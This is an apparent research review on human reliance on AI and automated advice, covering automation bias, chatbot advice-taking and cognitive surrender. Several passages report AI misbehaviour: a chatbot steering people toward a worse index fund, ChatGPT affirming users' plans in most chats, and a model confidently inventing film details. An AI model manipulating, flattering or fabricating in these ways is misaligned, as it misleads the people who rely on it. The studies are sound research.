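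The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a recent meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. People who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it to come from a human, while those who only evaluated it considered AI advice just as valid. A survey that asks people to rate AI advice in the abstract may therefore overstate their willingness to accept it themselves.

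Studies disagree about which people are most receptive to machine advice. A literature review that Protte and Mir Djawadi cite found that women were more averse to it than men. But the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment with 3,600 people in which women responded more than men to AI forecasts of the American stock market. People who knew more about AI also responded more, although investors on the whole preferred human expertise. A person's sex is probably a poor guide to how they will treat a machine's advice on a particular task.

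### Intelligence, consciousness and country populations

Most of this research was about algorithms in general. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people what kind of mind they saw in ChatGPT and then recorded whether they took its advice. They recruited the 410 participants, all American adults, online in the summer of 2024.

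In one task, the participants rated from 1 to 100 how far ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and about 43% gave the lowest possible rating. The participants then rated how capable it was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and guilt. The intelligence items averaged 59 and the experience items averaged 12.

In the other task, they answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, for example Colombia or Germany. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so it was right about as often as the participants were, roughly 62% of the time. Their first answer differed from the advice in 39% of cases, and they switched in 58% of those, which left their accuracy unchanged.

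People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. In the researchers' model, a ten-point increase in attributed intelligence went with roughly three more percentage points of switching. Attributions of experience were weakly associated with taking its advice less often. The correlation between attributed consciousness and advice-taking was −0.10, too small to establish a negative link, but the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. The researchers suggest that people may think an emotional machine is biased or unpredictable, at least on factual questions, and that a capacity for emotion may matter more for relationship advice.

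This is the closest match in chatbot research to Weizenbaum's suggestion. People are more likely to follow what ChatGPT says about Colombia if they think it is clever, but not if they think it has feelings.

But this is a correlation, and it could have at least three explanations. People may take a machine's advice because they think it is intelligent. They may instead come to think it is intelligent because they took its advice, since people don't like to think they deferred to something stupid. Or something else may cause both. Someone who knows little geography, for example, might be impressed by any program that names a country without hesitating, and might also have good reason to drop their own guesses.

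The design helps a little to rule out these alternatives. About half the participants rated ChatGPT before the quiz and half after it, and their average ratings of intelligence were nearly the same, so the quiz did not noticeably raise them. The result also can't come simply from some people choosing high numbers for everything, because then ratings of experience should have gone with advice-taking too. But people like the man who is bad at geography could still explain it. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants that the adviser is brilliant and the other half that it is mediocre, then give everybody the same advice.

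The experiment also found no sign of algorithm aversion. People whose advice happened to be better did not follow it more, and the rate of switching did not fall between the first twenty questions and the last twenty. This is probably because participants did not learn the correct answers as they went along, so they could not tell when the advice on a question such as the population of Colombia was wrong.

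### Giving up a dollar to an AI that predicts you

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) varied whether people thought an AI was involved at all. They used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a decision theory puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted your choice.

Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking only Box B meant giving up $1 whatever Box B held.

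In the first study, 41 of 100 people left the dollar behind when an AI decided what was in Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel did. In a second study with 601 people, the share was 15% with a random process and between 42% and 45% with an AI. Exchanging a few messages with the AI beforehand made no difference. No real prediction took place in any condition, so the difference came entirely from what people thought about AI.

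Leaving the dollar is not necessarily foolish. Some philosophers argue that if the AI predicts you well enough, choosing only Box B is evidence that the box is full, and you should act on that evidence. If the prediction is right with probability p, taking only Box B pays $3 with probability p, or 3p on average. Taking both pays $1 with probability p and $4 otherwise, or 4 − 3p on average. Box B alone is therefore better on average only if p is above two-thirds.

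Participants in the second study had been told nothing about the AI's record, yet on average they put its accuracy at 62% to 63%, which is better than chance but below the threshold. People who left the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took it did. So mentioning an AI raised both belief in prediction and the number of people who gave up money, but that belief does not explain which people gave it up. Naito and Shirado suggest that giving up the money also requires a tendency to act as you expect yourself to act. Their evidence comes mainly from a computational model and from participants' explanations of their choices.

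People's feelings about AI were unrelated to their choice. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for leaving it. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to leave it.

The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In a third study, 303 people read stories with the same structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application for freelance work. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 11% of cases without a prediction, 27% when an AI had predicted their choice, and 37% when a human expert had.

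In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. The share of this group taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the final one, about twice the share in the second study's random condition. Across both groups, people's stated belief in the AI's accuracy stayed around 58%.

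These participants treated Naito and Shirado's AI as an authority on themselves, but it gave them no advice to follow. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the label "AI" influences people than that believing a machine smart makes them obey it.

### Disliking AI and following it anyway

If a good opinion of a machine makes people follow it, people with a low opinion of it should resist its advice. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested something close to this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), written for a Russian security news site, describes the experiments. Participants made investments with real gains and losses. The researchers first asked whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Participants then made a provisional investment, were randomly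 given advice from a human or an AI, and could change the amount.

In all three experiments, people shifted their judgments about as much in response to the AI's advice as to the human adviser's. In one experiment, which also measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's advice. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks useful.

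*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, an earlier abstract by Musso, reports two such experiments with 716 people. Advice from humans and AI again had a similar influence overall, even on people who preferred humans. But participants with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. A preference for humans may therefore affect behaviour only when it is strong.

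The source of advice can matter in other circumstances too. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes research in which people took financial advice from a romantic partner, an AI, or a partner who had used an AI. They were equally likely to follow the partner with or without the AI's help, and preferred both to the AI alone. Unlike the anonymous advisers in Musso and Kappes's experiments, a partner offers affection as well as financial judgement.

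These experiments tested dislike and distrust, which are different from a low opinion of a machine's intelligence. A woman may hate what AI is doing to her profession and still think it knows more about index funds than she does. If she follows its advice, her behavior fits the claim that people defer to machines they think are smart. Her case also shows that asking people how they feel about AI is a bad way to find out whether it influences them.

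### How far pension savers moved

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured the influence of AI advice on 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who bore the investment risk in their workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio that an AI had recommended, and could then revise the division. A bonus depended on how the portfolio performed.

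Choi and colleagues had two recommendations, both from OpenAI models that had seen the same product information. One was aggressive, with a lot of money in risky products, and the other was conservative. Each participant saw one at random and knew only that it came from an AI. The researchers then placed every portfolio on a scale from 0, the conservative recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. If people given the conservative advice ended at 0.30 on average and people given the aggressive advice at 0.67, the effect of the advice would be the difference, 0.37, because second thoughts should be equally common in both groups and cancel out.

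The actual difference was also about 0.37, so people's portfolios differed by about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Of the participants, 81% changed something. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the recommended change. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation, but the explanation had no detectable effect.

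Earlier research would predict that people move only partway towards advice. Choi and colleagues cite studies in which people moved towards another person's advice but still gave too much weight to their own first answer. They also cite a 2026 study of algorithmic forecasts in which the weight people gave the forecast depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own.

The Korean savers relied more on their own judgement than on the advice, but a single recommendation from an unnamed AI still changed how much risk they took with a pension. It did not detectably improve their return relative to that risk. Everyone's advice came from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the same numbers from a human adviser would have had a larger or smaller effect.

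### A better adviser and the same donation

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in opinion but none in behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some decided alone. Others first discussed the decision in a live text chat with either another participant or ChatGPT, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was.

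People rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure, which is a large gap in psychology. But there was no sign that ChatGPT had more influence on donations. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a difference of a few pounds.

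The content of the advice partly explains this. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all twenty attempts. In conversation, it accommodated what the user wanted, so its recommendations came to resemble those of ordinary participants. It affirmed the donor's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Donors cannot defer to an adviser who already agrees with them, just as the weight of advice cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate.

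The subject of the advice may also have mattered, because how generous to be depends partly on a person's own values, while a country's population does not. A person can think an adviser highly rational without accepting that it knows better than she does how much of her winnings to keep.

People do donate more when an AI tries to persuade them to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI with professional canvassers, who each asked people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did. By contrast, Maier and colleagues had told ChatGPT only that a user would ask for advice.

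### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Colombatto and colleagues asked their participants at the end how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the country quiz and how much they trusted it in general. Trust on the quiz was more strongly correlated with how often people had switched (0.58) than general trust was (0.41). Squaring these correlations shows that trust on the quiz accounts for about a third of the differences between people in how often they switched, and general trust for about a sixth. Even the larger share may be too high, because participants answered these questions last, and those who remembered switching often may have concluded that they must trust ChatGPT.

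*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found a similar pattern in donations to charity. Each additional point of trust in a particular chatbot went with €0.97 more for the charity it represented. Participants' attitude to AI in general did not significantly predict donations, though the result was close to the usual threshold. In Musso and Kappes's experiment too, general distrust did not predict how far people moved. What people think of a particular adviser on a particular task is a better guide to whether they will follow it than what they think of AI in general.

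In the quiz experiment, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT also reported trusting it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, but they were no more likely to take its advice. A company that made its chatbot seem more conscious might therefore get better trust ratings in a survey without making people more likely to follow the chatbot's advice, at least on factual questions.

Trust in an adviser's good intentions may matter less than expected. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted the worse of two index funds, and the share of people who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's service and disclosed the bank's vested interest.

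Advice can also affect people who reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which disagreement from an AI was associated with lower confidence in their own judgement. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. Researchers who counted only changed answers would have missed any influence on this group.

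Raees and Papangelis point out that even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether people follow the right advice, because someone can trust a program just for agreeing with them. Kappes, as Antipov reports, sees a similar gap between attitude and use outside the laboratory. He notes that worry about AI is growing in Britain and the United States while more people use it for study, work and their private lives, and that young people use it more than older people do, although they like it less.

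## Automation bias: acting on a machine's output without checking it

A driver who follows a satnav into a traffic jam probably does so because it was right on most earlier trips, planning the route herself would take time, and she has other cars to watch. She probably has no opinion about whether it understands roads.

Relying on the satnav in this way is an example of automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in the 1990s with aircraft cockpits in mind. The aviation industry had automated more and more of flying to reduce human error, and Mosier and Skitka suspected that the new aids would cause a new kind of error.

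An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it. For example, a pilot might overlook a falling fuel gauge because no warning sounded. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong prompt from the aid, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a screen shows a fire warning, even though the engine's gauges read normal.

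### People with an aid and people without one

People also miss things when they have no aid, so counting omission errors doesn't show that automation causes them. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an aid.

Skitka had eighty students each fly eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took nearly constant attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Skitka told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, and that their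 gauges and map were always right.

The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The group without an aid had no wrong prompts to follow, and its score in the third row is calculated from Skitka's totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong prompt | 2.1 | about 6 |
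| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so the aid itself made students less watchful. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, although they could have seen that each was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

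Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve. If people kept behaving the same way, an aid like this would raise the total score as long as it failed on fewer than roughly one event in five. Skipping the checks may therefore have been a reasonable way to get a good score, though it would be a poor policy where one missed warning could bring down an aircraft.

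On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its prompts were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Although they underestimated its reliability, they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong prompts, so over-reliance in this experiment did not depend on overrating the aid.

Students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate obeyed more wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt more strongly that it relieved them of responsibility (0.66). Skitka asked about these beliefs after the flights, so some students may have been explaining to themselves why they had relied on the aid. The aid did make the group as a whole more accurate.

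### A second person, training and accountability

Real cockpits usually have two people, and the second might catch what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong prompts. The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors.

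The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so their attention was often elsewhere. Each partner may also have relied on the other to keep watch. Earlier research had found that people often put in less effort in groups than alone, but this experiment did not establish whether that happened. A companion study at NASA found that automation bias also persisted among pilots flying in crews of two, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

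The same experiment varied what students were told beforehand. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's prompts and others that they must. A final group also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. This group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for students told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told only that they could. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt, which made no difference.

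None of this reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported this result in the published version of the study. The likely reason is that a wrong prompt can remind people of their training, but they get no such reminder when the aid misses an event. To catch the event, they have to keep checking the gauges without being prompted.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making professional pilots accountable for how they used automation would improve their performance. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, which present flight information on computer screens. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were assigned to, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may be because feeling accountable made them careful, or because careful pilots are more inclined to feel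 accountable.

When the pilots described how they reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely reports having confirmed an engine fire on the gauges may not have done so. To find out whether people check a machine, researchers therefore need to record what people look at as well as ask them afterwards.

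Accountability worked better in a later experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who did not. The type of accountability seems to matter, since a pilot held responsible for speed has little reason to check a gauge.

### Where attention goes

Researchers used to treat automation bias separately from complacency, which in this field means watching a machine less closely than the situation requires. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both largely as effects of attention.

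Their explanation starts with workload. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and work they must do by hand competes with the automated task for their attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick task competed with the gauges in this way. It made sense for students to watch the target, because the circle drifted off it as soon as they stopped steering, while the aid usually told them what they needed to know if they stopped watching the gauges.

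Because the machine works, looking away has no bad consequences for a long time, and every uneventful hour makes it seem safer to look less often. When the machine fails, the person may not be looking at the instrument that would reveal the failure, or may look at it without taking in the reading, much as people read a page while thinking about something else. The result is an omission error if the aid is silent at that moment and a commission error if it issues a wrong prompt. A failure brings attention back to the machine, at least for a while, only if someone notices it.

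People are worse at catching an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. In a 1993 experiment that the review draws on, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. The system's reliability stayed the same throughout for some people and switched between high and low for others. The first group missed many more of its failures. People had no such trouble when monitoring the engines was their only task.

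Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is a little stronger than Skitka's results support. Teaching students about the bias cut their commission errors by about a third, compared with students who had only been told they could check. But the students with the best training still followed more than two of the six wrong prompts.

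On this account, looking away can still be reasonable. Attention is limited, and someone who watched a nearly perfect instrument all day would neglect everything else. We can call a person complacent only if we know how often they should have looked.

### Why a better aid can hide its errors better

When an aid is right 94% of the time, a person who checks every prompt finds a mistake about once in 17 checks. If the aid improves to 99.9%, she finds one in a thousand. Each check takes the same work, but she now gets very little practice in recognising mistakes. People can therefore become worse at catching an aid's remaining errors as it improves.

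Suppose an aid makes ten mistakes in a hundred cases and its users catch seven, so three get through. An improved version makes four mistakes, but its users pay less attention and catch one. Three mistakes still get through, so the improvement has only made up for the users' lost vigilance. If the aid improves further and makes two mistakes, fewer get through than before, even if users catch neither.

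The greater danger is that people will rely on a human check that catches far fewer mistakes than it used to. In the example, users missed 30% of the old aid's mistakes. A manager who assumes they will miss the same share of the new aid's four mistakes would expect 1.2 to get through, but three do.

### Following a robot that had just failed

Skitka's students had to detect failures that were easy to overlook. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested what people do after seeing a machine fail.

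The main experiment had 26 participants. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of them to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it, and for half of the participants it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. In the conference room, participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they had come in by another door, which had exit signs.

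Another 16 people took part in follow-up versions. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, it made an obvious error during the emergency, directing them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. All five exceptions came from the follow-ups, since everyone in the main experiment had followed the robot. Only the obvious errors made people question the robot, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), and even then some still went towards the dark room.

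Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people believed that robots "know more about the world than they really do". This would resemble the ELIZA effect, although the robot used an arrow rather than sentences. His colleagues also suggested that the robot had become an authority figure whom people were more willing to obey under time pressure.

But the experiment did not compare the robot with a human guide or an illuminated arrow on a stand. People who come out into smoke may follow any bright, clear sign, in which case their behaviour has little to do with robots. The participants may also have guessed that the fire was part of the study and that no university would send them into danger. Or they might reasonably have supposed that an emergency robot had information about where the fire was, even if it was bad at finding a conference room.

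Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues object in *More Than Trust* (2024) that complying with an instruction is different from trusting whoever gives it. Robinette's team had asked participants afterwards whether using the robot meant they trusted it. That question may have prompted them to agree and concealed their other reasons for using it.

Weerawardhana and colleagues showed 46 participants videos of robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply and why. In a fire alarm, 93% said they would follow a robot with a roughly human upper body, but only 25% said they would hand the same robot their identity documents. If compliance measured general trust in the robot, the two figures should have been closer. Some participants explained that the robot's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, while others based their answers on the situation or on robots they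 had seen in the media. Participants were responding to videos, and they might act differently in a real fire.

People do not always forgive a robot's mistakes, either. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way through virtual mazes and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. They found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a two-round navigation task. Urgency may explain the difference from the smoky corridor. The task may also explain it, because a robot that guides badly in one round has failed at the same job it will do in the next.

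In a later simulation, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had a robot direct people away from where a crowd was heading (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, 2020). People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation. This suggests that at least some of them were weighing its advice and could be persuaded by a reason.

### Saving effort or believing the machine superior

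Researchers offer two main reasons why people follow wrong prompts. One is that people skip checking to save effort, so they never find the contradicting evidence. The other is that they see the evidence but discount it because they think the machine knows better. Both lead to the same action, so counting commission errors cannot show which reason applies.

Skitka separated them in three further studies by giving students written scenarios that set out both sources of information, so that checking took no effort. In one study, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

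Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students showed no general preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Averages were also close to zero in a story about a car that might be overheating (−0.01, with 69 students) and one about a nuclear reactor (0.04, with 61). Skitka concluded that people in her flight simulations had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and then dismissing them.

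In the car and reactor stories, one source recommended acting and the other recommended leaving things alone. People tended to favour action, whether that advice came from the computer or the gauges. The preference was strongest when doing nothing could release radioactivity, and it disappeared when stopping the car meant pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood. The wrong prompts in the flight simulations were usually instructions to press a button, so some of the students who obeyed them may have been acting as a precaution.

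The scenarios are good evidence that people don't automatically prefer a computer to a gauge. They are weaker evidence about whether people believe the machine is superior in everyday life, because Skitka told the students exactly how reliable each source was. People who use a medical or legal program rarely know how reliable it is and must rely on their impressions. Her flight students may also have thought the aid was worse than the gauges but better than they were at watching four gauges while steering. That belief would lead them to skip checking the gauges, so both explanations can apply at once.

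Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew a more mixed conclusion from their 2000 accountability experiment than the scenarios suggest. They attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors both to a failure to take other information into account and to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement. The evacuation experiment cannot separate these causes, because a person who followed the robot may have overlooked the marked exit, or seen it and thought that the robot knew better.

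The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of risks from advanced AI, discusses automation bias alongside human autonomy. It draws on the accountability experiment and Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as well as newer studies of AI decision support and national security. The error rates in the older work, however, are specific to particular simulators. How often people make mistakes depends on what else they have to do, how the machine presents its output and what they are held accountable for. It also depends on how hard the output is to check, according to a systematic review of medical decision aids cited in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026).

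Liu and Gao's own experiments suggest that the content of a message matters too. They asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When a note falsely reported that a safeguard was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note falsely reported that a safeguard was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models searched for the safeguard and found it. The experiments tested language models, so the result may not carry over to people. But a false alarm also gives a person something specific to look for, which a false assurance does not.

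## What people do when a chatbot gives them wrong answers

Skitka's students could have caught every wrong prompt by glancing at a gauge or a map. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only what they already know to check the answer against. In 2026, three research teams knowingly gave people wrong chatbot answers and recorded how they responded.

### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

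Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School report experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to seven such problems. Most participants had ChatGPT in a window next to the problem and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation.

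The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without a chatbot. The others opened it on just over half of the problems.

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and access to a faulty one lowered it by about 15. These figures include problems on which people never opened the chatbot. When they opened it, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

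The second of those percentages exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, so some people who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway. Comparing the two groups allows a rough correction. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, the whole drop in accuracy came from the 53% of problems on which they opened it, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So for every hundred times people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, and in about 27 of those they would otherwise have answered correctly. That is still a large effect, since they were free to ignore the chatbot and could have checked its answers with a little arithmetic.

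Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a job but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they associate with particular errors rather than a general habit of dependence. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, because people can now get an answer without much intuition or deliberation.

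Their experiments did not measure scrutiny directly, however. They counted a consultation that returned a wrong answer as surrender if the person gave that answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the problem. Of these consultations, 73% were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. Someone who worked through a problem carefully and made the same mistake as the chatbot would count as having surrendered.

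The chatbot also made people more confident, with average ratings of 77 out of 100 among those who had it and 65 among those who did not. A little of this increase was justified, because correct answers helped more than wrong ones hurt, raising overall accuracy from about 46% to about 51%. But people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

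### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for all but one of the problems, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without a chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with a time limit solved 71% of the problems when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong. Without a limit, the figures were 80% and 20%. People with a time limit and a correct chatbot therefore did better than people with no limit and no chatbot. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told good advice from bad. But people with a time limit who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one.

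In the third experiment, 450 people again had access to the chatbot for all but one problem. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each answer whether it was correct. The payment and feedback raised how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%. The people who got both also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

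| Problems solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People whose chatbot was wrong did much worse than people who had to think for themselves, even with money at stake and immediate feedback. Each participant got either both payment and feedback or neither, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

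Across the three experiments, people who did better on a two-minute reasoning test, and those who said they enjoyed hard thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition), were less likely to adopt wrong answers. In the second experiment, though, neither measure predicted whether people followed the chatbot once they had opened it. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, as people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the problems, so relying on the chatbot may have affected people's trust rather than the reverse. In Musso and Kappes's investment experiment, general distrust of AI had not predicted how far people moved.

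### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People who are unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether a chatbot makes them less likely to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Texts on the internet rarely mention such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. They used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got the questions wrong. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model's answer was a 2007 Fiat 500, with the added claim that the car reflected her practical, resourceful nature.

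In both experiments, everyone could leave questions blank, and nobody had to consult the AI. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and used wrong answers they had recorded earlier. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 3%.

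The researchers counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so these figures include answers that people may not have believed. The next experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those who could consult AI rated theirs at 76 and got 10% right.

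Some of this loss must have come from people giving up correct answers, because the share of correct answers fell by about two-thirds across the experiments without payment, from 27.5% to 9.2%. That share would have stayed the same if the AI had only replaced blanks with wrong answers.

For about half of the participants in the last three experiments, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. Answering therefore made money on average only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these experiments, payment did not significantly change how often people declined. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten the rules, so they repeated the rules with every question in the last two experiments. In the final experiment, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, much as a search engine may show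 an unrequested AI summary.

| AI answer | Payment | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic | ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful with the AI. When they could choose whether to see its answer, they asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment, and they got more questions right. But they still answered far too often. With AI on request, people under the payment rules got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, a loss of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question.

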